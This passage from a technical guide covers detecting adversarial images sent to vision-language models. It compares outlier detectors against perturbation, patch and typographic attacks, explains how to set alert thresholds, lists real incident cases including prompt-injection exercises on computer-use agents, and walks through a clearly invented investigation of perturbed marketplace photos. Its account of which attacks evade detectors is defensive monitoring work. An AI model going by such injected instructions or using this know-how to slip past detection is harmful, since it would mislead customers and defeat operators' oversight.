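- The proof assumes that each image has one correct label. A model that writes text can give many acceptable answers, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

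The check also requires true-positive and false-positive rates, which is another reason to ask developers for them. Tramèr could not derive a useful limit from papers that reported only an AUC.

### General out-of-distribution detectors

Many monitoring products use general out-of-distribution detectors, which developers designed to find unfamiliar pictures. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 of them on attacked images and judged all 16 inadequate. These AUCs are for a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet:

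| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |
| A variant of Mahalanobis distance | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Highest category probability | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |

Mahalanobis distance detected PGD attacks almost perfectly but was useless against DeepFool on the same model and photographs. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, so there is less to detect. Testing only against PGD would not have revealed this weakness.

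The 4.1% in the bottom row means that the detector nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones, because PGD had made the classifier extremely confident. Eleven of the other detectors had AUCs of about 5% or less against that attack. In a log, these detectors would rank the attacked images among the least suspicious entries.

The nearest-neighbour result contrasts sharply with the 99.7% that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured with CLIP on ImageNet. Lorenz and colleagues attacked the classifier's final answer, whereas the CLIP attacks targeted the embedding that the score examines. The models also differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the poor results for attacks on the joint embeddings of ALBEF and TCL.

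The last column is also the best available evidence on adversarial patches. The patch covered 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of a 224-pixel-square image. Mahalanobis distance detected it fairly well on this model, but its AUC was only 51% to 70% in tests on the smaller ResNet-18 classifier. These results are for classifiers' vectors, and comparable results for the pooled embeddings of vision-language models don't seem to exist. Lorenz and colleagues also list results for a transformer, the type of network in most modern vision encoders, but the figures in every row match those for another model and dataset. This is probably a copying error, so the transformer results shouldn't count as evidence.

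Research from 2025 still describes out-of-distribution detectors as vulnerable to attack. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says the robustness of these detectors hasn't been studied enough, and cites earlier work in which attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar images greatly reduced their accuracy. *HALO* (2025) argues that a robust classifier isn't enough and that training has to include attacks on both kinds of image. An attacker can therefore also alter an unfamiliar image so that the detector scores it as familiar. An investigator who finds a chest X-ray with a low outlier score in the shop's log should treat that score as suspicious.

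### Text in images

Text-in-image attacks are easier to carry out than faint perturbations because they need only legible words. The SCAM benchmark tested 99 vision-language models on photographs with misleading labels. The models' accuracy fell by 26% on average, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. There appears to be no published AUC or detection rate for an embedding outlier score on such images, so an operator who needs one has to measure it.

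Research on CLIP gives some reason to doubt that embedding scores can reliably separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. According to *Not What You Asked For*, specialised components in the later layers of CLIP's vision encoder pass information about written text into the pooled vector. A misleading label therefore changes the embedding, but a harmless label does so through the same components, and ordinary pictures often contain text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists street signs, billboards, neon signs and watermarks among the common kinds.

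Existing collections include photographs of everyday objects with the attack text on a sticky note. If these are compared with photographs that contain no text, a high AUC may show only that the score reacts to sticky notes. The test therefore needs three versions of each photograph: one without a note, one with a harmless or correct note, and one with a misleading note. The AUC for the last two versions shows whether the score can separate attacks from ordinary text. It may well be close to 50%, because nothing about how the embeddings of clean images are distributed makes a false word more unusual than a true one.

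Comparing embeddings from two encoders might work better. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the components that make CLIP sensitive to text and switches them off without retraining the model. An operator could embed each image with both the normal and the modified encoder. A large difference would mean that written words account for much of the embedding, which would justify an alert for a photograph of a shoe but not for an order page. *Dyslexify* proposes the modified encoder as a defence, and its use for detection is untested.

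*PVDetector* (2026) looks for planted instructions inside the language model by checking whether its internal activations show a violation of the rules for its assigned task. It missed none of the images with embedded commands on either of the two vision-language models tested. This has to be weighed against the false-positive rate, since a detector that flagged every image would also miss none. The result still suggests that operators who can record the language model's hidden states may find a signal there that outlier scores on the image embedding miss.

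### Models that write text

The studies by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues and by Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested models that match images with text. Most deployed systems use larger models that write answers, and there is much less evidence about how well embedding scores work for those models.

*AVERT* (2026), tested on four vision-language models and four benchmarks, targets faint perturbations that plant an instruction in the image. In the paper's experiments, the planted answers depended on a few directions in the values the model computes for the image tokens. AVERT can estimate those directions without examples of attacks by comparing an image with statistics from clean images. So even an attack on the model's response seems to leave a deviation from clean images, though that deviation may appear in the model's internal values and not in the pooled embedding.

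AVERT decides whether an image is adversarial by examining both that deviation and the model's answer, including whether the answer depends on the question. AVERT reports a better balance of defence and usefulness than two other methods, one that cleans up the image and one that hides some image tokens. This result supports storing more than one pooled vector for high-stakes sessions, although it doesn't measure how often an outlier score alone would catch adversarial images.

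A second multimodal model can read a visible instruction in an image, so it may help with the doctored order page, but it doesn't replace embedding measurements for detecting faint perturbations. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that browse the web, found that researchers had studied the detection of planted instructions in images far less than in text. *MPIDetector* (2026) reports that current multimodal models consistently failed to spot one group of images in that benchmark, web pages with imperceptible pixel changes.

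### From test collections to daily traffic

In the tests of GeoDetect, the clean test images and the reference images came from the same collection. The images a shop receives from its customers vary more. If 2% of them are harmless but unfamiliar, and half of those score above the threshold, the false-positive rate rises by one percentage point, or 10,000 extra alerts per million images. No published AUC for GeoDetect includes these alerts. PIP's extra false alarms on unfamiliar photographs showed that the effect can be large.

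Lorenz and colleagues see a basic conflict in which detectors do well either on attacks or on natural changes in the data, but rarely on both. A score that is insensitive to new kinds of picture may also miss attacks, while one sensitive enough to pick up faint perturbations may also flag pictures from a new camera. An operator's test set should therefore contain ordinary images, harmless novelties and attacks, with results reported separately for each group. For the shop, the novelties could be the first photographs of garden furniture, a batch of scanned receipts and pictures from a new version of the phone app.

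In the published tests, the detector also received the exact pixels that the attack produced. On a real service, a phone app may compress the image and the server may resize it first. These steps can weaken a faint perturbation, so fewer attacks may succeed, but they can also remove part of what the detector would have measured. The operator should send test attacks through the normal upload route and record whether each one changed the model's response and whether its score crossed the threshold. Images that changed the response without crossing the threshold matter most, because they are successful attacks that the detector missed.

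## Setting alert thresholds and investigating an incident

An outlier score triggers an alert only when it crosses a threshold that the operator sets. The best threshold depends on the detector, how many images the service receives, how rare attacks are, and how many alerts the staff can check in a day.

### Choosing a threshold from clean scores

The threshold should come from clean images that the operator didn't use to build the reference set or train the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far split each of their photograph collections into 70% for training, 15% for validation (including choosing the threshold), and 15% for the final test. An operator can split reviewed traffic the same way, but should keep all the images from one account in the same part. Otherwise, ten photographs of one customer's lamp could be spread across all three parts, and the test would overstate the detector's performance.

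The operator can then set the threshold in three steps.

1. Decide what share α of clean images the staff can afford to check.
2. Score n held-out clean images and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply α by n + 1, round down to get k, and flag any new image that scores higher than the k-th score on the list.

If new clean images resemble the held-out ones, each has a k/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the shape of the score distribution. With 20,000 held-out clean images and α = 5%, k is 1,000, and the actual false-positive rate will probably be between 4.7% and 5.3%.

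Strict thresholds need far more held-out images. Suppose the shop receives a million images a day and its staff can check 100 alerts. Then α is 0.01%, k is 2, and the threshold is the second-highest of the 20,000 scores. One odd photograph could move it a long way, and the number of false alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 280 a day. With a million held-out images, k would be 100 and the threshold would be much steadier. The shop could collect that many images in 100 days from its random 1% sample.

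Staff can't check all million images in the sample by hand, but they should review the few hundred with the highest scores and remove any attacks. If ten in every million images are attacks, the sample will contain about ten. Any high-scoring attacks left in the sample will raise the threshold and make similar attacks harder to catch.

### What a threshold costs

In its developers' test, the response-profile detector caught 92.85% of attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate. The table applies those rates to a day of the shop's traffic with ten attacks, and to an investigation already narrowed to 2,000 images, 40 of them attacks.

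| | Live traffic | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Attacks among them | 10 | 40 |
| True alerts | 9 | 37 |
| False alerts | 50,000 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are attacks | 0.02% | 27% |

At 30 seconds per alert, checking the live alerts would take more than 400 hours, or about 52 eight-hour shifts, and would find nine attacks. Checking the alerts in the investigation would take just over an hour and would find 37 attacks.

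In both cases, an alert multiplies the odds that an image is an attack by 92.85/5, or about 18.6. In live traffic, that raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,400. In the investigation, the odds start higher, at 1 to 49, because the investigator has already narrowed the search, and an alert raises them to about 1 to 2.6.

For the same reason, accuracy is a poor guide when attacks are rare. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report 94% accuracy for the same test, but a detector that never flagged anything would be about 99.999% accurate on the shop's traffic.

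The next table shows the estimated effect of stricter thresholds. The estimates are based on the detector's AUC of 98.7% and assume that the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | True alerts a day | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 9 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 79% | 8 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 52% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 28% | 3 | 100 |

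Only the first row is supported by a measurement. The detector would probably do worse than the table shows at the strictest thresholds, where extreme scores from clean images matter most.

A threshold with a high false-positive rate can still be practical for a small, risky part of the traffic. If the assistant uses its refund tool 400 times a day, a false-positive rate of 5% means about 20 unnecessary checks a day, which one employee could handle. The shop could hold the flagged refunds for approval and use a threshold with a much lower false-positive rate for everything else.

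All these figures describe a favourable case, in which the detector had trained on the same attack, the images were small CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attacker ignored the detector. When the attacker took the detector into account, the AUC for the same type of attack and dataset was 82.4%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the detector would then catch about 37% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. The investigator would find 15 of the 40 attacks, with the same 98 false alerts.

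### Using a weak score to rank suspects

A score too weak for live alerts can still save an investigator time. The simple distance scores had an AUC of about 70% against adaptive attacks. An investigator who sorts the 2,000 images by a score with that AUC and reviews the top 200 can expect to find 11 or 12 attacks, compared with four in a random 200. In live traffic with ten attacks a day, each day's top 200 images would contain an attack only about once every 40 days.

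Ranking also doesn't require a threshold. The investigator starts at the top and stops when time runs out or the images are no longer interesting. One confirmed attack may be enough, because its neighbours, its source and the responses to it can lead to the others. But the score has to rank attacks above clean images at least on average, and some published scores do the opposite for certain attacks. Looking at a few dozen images from the bottom of the list is a quick way to check for this.

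### The time needed to score live traffic

Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed several detectors on one image at a time, using an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. The times include running the vision encoder but not loading the image.

| Method | Time per image | Images per second | GPU time for a million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 5.8–5.9 ms | 170–171 | 1.6 hours |
| Nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance | 6.0–6.2 ms | 162–167 | 1.7 hours |
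| Response profile, original image only | 12.8–12.9 ms | 78 | 3.6 hours |
| Response profile, with three altered copies | 29.3–30.1 ms | 33–34 | 8.1–8.3 hours |

The distance scores took at most 0.4 ms longer than the confidence score, so running the encoder presumably took up most of their time. If an operator already has the embedding from the deployed model, computing the distance scores would add very little time, although a large reference set could increase it.

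A million images a day is about 12 a second on average. One GPU could run even the slowest method at that rate, but it would fall behind if traffic reached three times the average. To avoid this, the shop could run a distance score on every image and use the slower method only on images the score flags at a lenient threshold, but attacks with ordinary distances would never reach the second check.

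A 30 ms delay is unlikely to bother anyone waiting for a written answer. The score also only has to be ready before the assistant does something hard to undo, such as paying a refund, so the answer can start without it. For most services, staff time spent on false alerts will be a bigger obstacle to live scoring than computation.

### Real incidents on the public record

There are few public examples of anyone investigating this kind of attack. The July 2026 release of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has 68 case studies, of which fewer than a third are real incidents and the rest are exercises. Four of the real incidents involve manipulated or fabricated images:

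| Case | Images used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites, reported in 2022 | Brand logos that the attackers had altered by hand | The altered logos fooled one image classifier, but other parts of the detector flagged the sites |
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Face photographs turned into video and fed through a virtual camera | Two people fraudulently collected $77 million |
| ID.me identity checks, 2020–2021 | Forged licences and selfies showing the same man in wigs | He received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits and went to prison |
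| ProKYC, reported in 2024 | Forged identity documents and deepfake selfie videos | Researchers found the tool on sale to criminals |

None of these incidents involved giving a manipulated image to a vision-language model, and none of the catalogue's summaries describes an attack being found through logged embeddings. The closest is the phishing case, in which analysts found the altered logos in the logs of a commercial detector. This supports keeping logs in general, but it isn't evidence for logging embeddings in particular. The attackers also used simple manual edits, whereas developers test most embedding detectors on computed perturbations.

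Some of the exercises are closer to the attacks that worry operators of vision-language models. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a PDF file and got Anthropic's computer-use agent to run a command that deleted the user's files. In 2025, the security blog Embrace the Red used text on a web page to get a computer-use agent to copy and run a command. These agents usually view pages as screenshots, so both exercises probably resemble text-in-image attacks, although MITRE describes them as prompt injection and social engineering.

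A case enters the ATLAS catalogue only if someone notices the attack and reports it, so the lack of cases could mean that such attacks are rare, or that few companies keep the records needed to recognise one. The AI Incident Database or companies' own disclosures may also contain cases that ATLAS lacks.

### A constructed incident: the boots with a split sole

ATLAS offers no real case to follow, so the incident below and all its numbers are invented. The shop from the earlier examples also lets outside sellers list used clothes and shoes. When a customer asks the assistant about a listing, the software gives the model the seller's photograph and description. The shop runs the model on its own servers.

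On Monday, a customer asks whether a pair of boots has any damage. The assistant answers "no visible damage", and she buys them. The boots arrive on Wednesday with a split sole. She can also see the split in the listing's photograph, and she complains.

Her complaint could easily end up in the returns queue. Microsoft recommends adding categories such as model manipulation to incident classification systems, because generic categories hide the information staff need to set priorities. It also recommends watching for sudden increases in user reports. A single complaint about boots won't show up as an increase, so someone has to recognise that the assistant's answer contradicts the picture.

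A member of staff opens the record and finds that the raw response matches what the customer saw, so no filter changed it. The photograph's hash matches that of the one now in the listing, so the seller hasn't replaced it. The split is visible in the resized image that the model received. If resizing had blurred it away, the incident would probably be an ordinary limitation of the system, which larger images would fix.

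Before it knows the cause of the incident, the shop stops the assistant from answering questions about the condition of this seller's goods and sends those questions to staff. Microsoft advises that staff should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even without knowing the cause.

### Placing a hold on the logs

A hold suspends the normal deletion of records that an investigation may need. It is urgent here because the shop deletes most images after three days, so Monday's images will disappear on Thursday. The hold covers

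- all resized images from Monday to Wednesday, with the encryption keys for those days;
- the prompts, responses, tool calls and embeddings from the same period, and the seller's older records;
- the model files, resizing software, system prompt and reference set that were in use;
- copies of the seller's current listing photographs, which the seller could replace at any time.

The keys are easy to forget, but the held files would be unreadable without them. Holding only the reported conversation would also be a mistake, because the shop could then delete the images needed to find related attacks.

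Nearly all of the held images belong to customers who have nothing to do with the incident. The shop should record the reason for the hold, limit who can open the images, and release the unrelated ones from the hold as soon as the search has identified the related records. The investigators work on copies and check the chain of hashes before they start. If a link in the chain is broken, someone might have altered or removed a record, and the investigators would first need to find out what happened to the log.

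A customer of a closed API can place a hold only on its own records, so it should also immediately ask the provider to preserve the matching records.

### Finding the image and its neighbours

The photograph of the boots has a higher outlier score than 91% of clean photographs of used shoes. That score is too ordinary for any practical live threshold to have flagged it, since the threshold would also have flagged the 9% of clean photographs that score at least as high.

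The investigator next searches for embeddings similar to the boots' among held images where customers had asked about an item's condition. The search uses embeddings from both the deployed model and a separate encoder, because the separate encoder may still find similar pictures if an attack has moved the boots' embedding in the deployed model. The combined results contain 2,000 different images.

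Most of the neighbours will be harmless photographs of used shoes on a pale background. A picture's closeness to the reported image shows that the encoder produced similar embeddings for both, but doesn't show that anyone altered the picture. If the assistant described damage correctly in nearly all the similar pictures, including the seller's others, the complaint would look like an isolated error.

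The investigator also checks the encoder's checksum in each record. The shop updated its encoder 12 days before the complaint, so all the held images are newer than the update and their embeddings are comparable.

### Grouping by account, source and response

Grouping the 2,000 images by customer account shows nothing unusual. The images came from questions by about 1,700 customers, none of whom asked about more than a few listings. The customers are the victims of the attack, so an investigator who checked only their accounts would miss it.

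Grouping by source is more informative. One seller, who joined the marketplace five weeks ago, supplied 52 of the images, while no other seller supplied more than 14. The assistant reported no damage in any of the 52. Staff check the photographs in case the seller simply has good stock, and find obvious damage in 41. For comparison, they find 60 photographs of damaged goods from other sellers, and the assistant missed the damage in six.

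Missing 41 out of 41 is far above the normal error rate of about 10%, but a difference this large can still have a cause other than an attack.

| Innocent explanation | Expected evidence | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| A new customer (here, a new seller) | The assistant has similar trouble with other new sellers of the same goods | It misses about 10% of visible damage for them too |
| A changed camera or new editing software | All the seller's photographs are unusual in the same way | Only the photographs of damaged goods are unusual |
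| An encoder update | Errors increase for all sellers on the day of the update | The error rate for other sellers was about 10% before and after |

The seller's 11 photographs of undamaged goods are the best evidence against a camera problem. A new camera would affect all 52 of the seller's photographs, but someone hiding damage would have no reason to alter these 11. Their typical outlier score is higher than those of 52% of clean images, compared with 90% for the 41 photographs of damaged goods. Damage itself could make a picture unusual, but photographs of damaged goods from other sellers typically score higher than only 55% of clean images.

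To check the encoder update for faults, staff use the random 1% sample of images and responses, which are kept for a year. Running the seller's pictures through the old encoder would be a weaker test because, if the errors disappeared, the update might be faulty or the pictures might be an attack made for the new encoder that fails on the old one.

Grouping can mislead an investigator who tries many groupings and reports only the most striking. With thousands of sellers, some will have a run of wrong answers by chance, so five wrong answers out of five would have been much weaker evidence than 41 out of 41.

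### Replaying the images

The investigator replays each of the 41 images that show damage with the same model version, the stored resized image, the full conversation, the same system prompt and the original sampling settings. The investigator first disconnects the tools, so that the replay can't send messages or pay refunds, and turns off any cache, which could return the same saved answer every time.

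Microsoft warns that a single test pass can't verify non-deterministic behaviour, so the investigator runs each image 20 times. For 40 of the images, the model misses the damage at least 16 times. For the other image, it misses the damage only twice, about what the normal error rate would produce, so the investigator treats that case as an ordinary mistake.

If the assistant had answered correctly in all 20 replays with the boots image, the original response would look like bad luck. But the true rate of wrong answers could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit). The investigator would also have to check whether the replays had left something out, such as an earlier message or a page the assistant had opened.

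The picture may not be the cause even when the model gives the wrong answer every time. The model also read the seller's description, which says the boots are in "excellent condition". To check whether the description caused the error, the investigator photographs the returned boots and replays the conversation with the new picture and the original description. The model mentions the split in 17 of 20 runs, so the description doesn't explain the error. Most investigations won't have an unaltered picture of the same object to compare, and this one does only because the customer sent the boots back.

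An error that recurs on replay may come from a difficult photograph rather than an attack. The investigator also replays the six damaged items that the assistant missed for other sellers, and it misses four of them again nearly every time because the damage is in shadow. Replaying can therefore distinguish consistent errors from chance ones, but it can't show whether an attack caused them.

### Comparing slightly altered copies

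The investigator next tests for errors that depend on very fine detail. They make copies of each image with a slight blur, a small shift or a minor change in contrast, and replay those 20 times too.

| Images | Wrong answers, original | Wrong answers, altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's 40 suspicious images | 93% | 21% |
| The four difficult images from other sellers | 95% | 94% |
| 54 damaged items the assistant had described correctly | 4% | 6% |

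The model responds differently to the seller's images than to those in either comparison group. Blurring a picture normally makes damage harder to see, but blurring the seller's images helps the model find it. Together with the seller's photographs of undamaged goods, which look unaltered, this is strong evidence that someone changed the pixels to hide the damage from the model.

The response-profile detector also uses altered copies, but it doesn't compare answers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that adding two measurements based on these copies to their basic set raised the share of attacks caught from 74% to 88% at a 5% false-positive rate. No other group of measurements added as much. They kept the changes weak because strong ones can alter the meaning of a clean image, though very weak ones may not disturb the attack.

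The test can miss manipulation or wrongly suggest it. A blur strong enough to remove the split would make the right answer impossible, so someone has to check that the split is still visible in the altered copies. If the wrong answers had persisted, the investigator would have looked for patches and planted text, which can survive a slight blur, before ruling out manipulation. If the answers for the 54 ordinary images had changed as much as those for the suspicious ones, the result would have shown only that the model is unstable on photographs of used shoes.

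### Estimating the scope

The investigator now has 40 confirmed images. The shop searches for their hashes and finds that customers asked about them 310 times in three days and bought 22 of the items. CoSAI suggests setting priorities by severity, the extent of the damage, legal exposure and the effect on customers. The same error would be far more serious in a service that checks medicine labels.

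The seller joined five weeks ago, so the attack may have started before the hold. The 90-day embedding store contains 65 older records from this seller. For records from the 12 days since the encoder update, the investigator can compare the embeddings directly with those of the confirmed images. The shop has deleted most of these older images, but it can still test any whose original remains in a live listing.

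It helps to report the results in separate categories:

- **Confirmed:** the image is available, and replay and altered copies both point to manipulation.
- **Probable:** the image has gone, but its embedding is close to those of confirmed images and the stored response reported no damage.
- **Possible:** only an embedding from the same seller remains, because the shop keeps responses for just 30 days.

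Publishing the sum of the three as a single number would hide how much of it is guesswork and leave out any attacks by other sellers. To look for those attacks, staff run the same tests on a random 300 of the 60,000 photographs that other sellers supplied for similar questions in the same period. They find no altered images.

### What an empty search means

If the investigator tests 300 of the 60,000 photographs and finds none altered, up to 1% of the full set, or 600 photographs, could still be altered, at the usual 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 60, the investigator would need to test about 3,000 and find none altered.

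A search of the whole log can also miss an attack. The shop may have deleted the relevant records, or one of its apps may never have sent records to the log. The attack may have produced an ordinary embedding, or one unlike the known example the investigator used for the search.

Suppose the investigator thought there was a 20% chance that a second seller had used the same method, and the search would find such an attack 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

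(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

The search has roughly halved the suspicion. To move it much closer to zero, the search would have to be much more sensitive.

The investigator can measure the search's sensitivity by sending known test attacks through the normal upload route and then running the search without being told where they are. If the search finds only 12 of 20 test attacks, an empty result is much weaker evidence that no attacks occurred than if it finds all 20. Test attacks that resemble the known example will overstate the search's ability to find new ones.

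The shop should also word its result carefully, stating which dates, upload routes and encoder versions it searched and how many test attacks the search found. MITRE, for example, records that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an email-based attack on its Copilot assistant that researchers had demonstrated, "with no evidence it was exploited in the wild", which is a weaker claim than that nobody exploited it.

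### Containing the attack

The shop has already restricted the assistant's answers about this seller. Microsoft describes two further stages. In the first 24 hours, the operator broadens the initial measures to cover variants of the attack. Over the following days or weeks, it fixes the underlying problem. CoSAI's containment measures include disabling tools, returning to an earlier model, limiting request rates and requiring human approval.

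For the second stage, the shop could send any photograph whose embedding lies close to a confirmed one to staff instead of the assistant. It should test this rule on the random sample before switching it on. If the rule matches 60 of the 300,000 sampled images from the past 30 days, it will send about 200 images a day to staff. Staff could manage that number, but a slightly larger distance threshold might match thousands.

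A rule like this catches only images that resemble the known ones, and Microsoft describes block lists as triage tools, not lasting solutions. In the longer term, whenever a customer asks about damage, the shop might ask the model about several slightly altered copies of the image and send the question to staff if the answers disagree. An attacker could adapt to this check too, so the shop would have to test it against attacks designed to evade it.

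The shop can't tell from the log who altered the photographs, so it shouldn't close the seller's account immediately. The seller may have used a dishonest photography service, or someone may have taken over the account. Pausing the listings protects customers while the shop asks the seller what happened. The shop should finish copying the evidence first, because the pause will alert whoever is responsible.

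Each stage needs a watch period with a stated condition for ending it. Here, the condition might be two weeks without a new confirmed adversarial image, while the assistant still misses no more than about 10% of visible damage. New cases from other sellers would mean that the shop had stopped one user of the method, but others were still using it.

### Adding the confirmed images to the tests

CoSAI recommends using incident material in later adversarial training and monitoring tools, and sharing anonymised descriptions of the attackers' methods. The shop can add the 40 confirmed images to the tests it runs before every change to the model, encoder or resizing software. It should store the resized pixels as well as the originals, run each image several times, and record the answer and the outlier score.

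The 40 images probably come from one person using one method, so they are closer to one example of an attack than to 40. If the shop trains a detector on 30 of them and tests it on the other ten, it will score well even if it has learned only how this seller photographs shoes. The test set should therefore include the 11 unaltered photographs from the same seller, the clean images that raised false alerts during the investigation, and the four images with damage in shadow.

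The shop also has to remove the confirmed images and their near-copies from its reference sets, recompute the clean scores and set new thresholds. If a later model describes the damage correctly in all 40 photographs, it may be more robust, or the old perturbations may not work on a different encoder. The shop would need to test the new model with attacks made for it to find out which.
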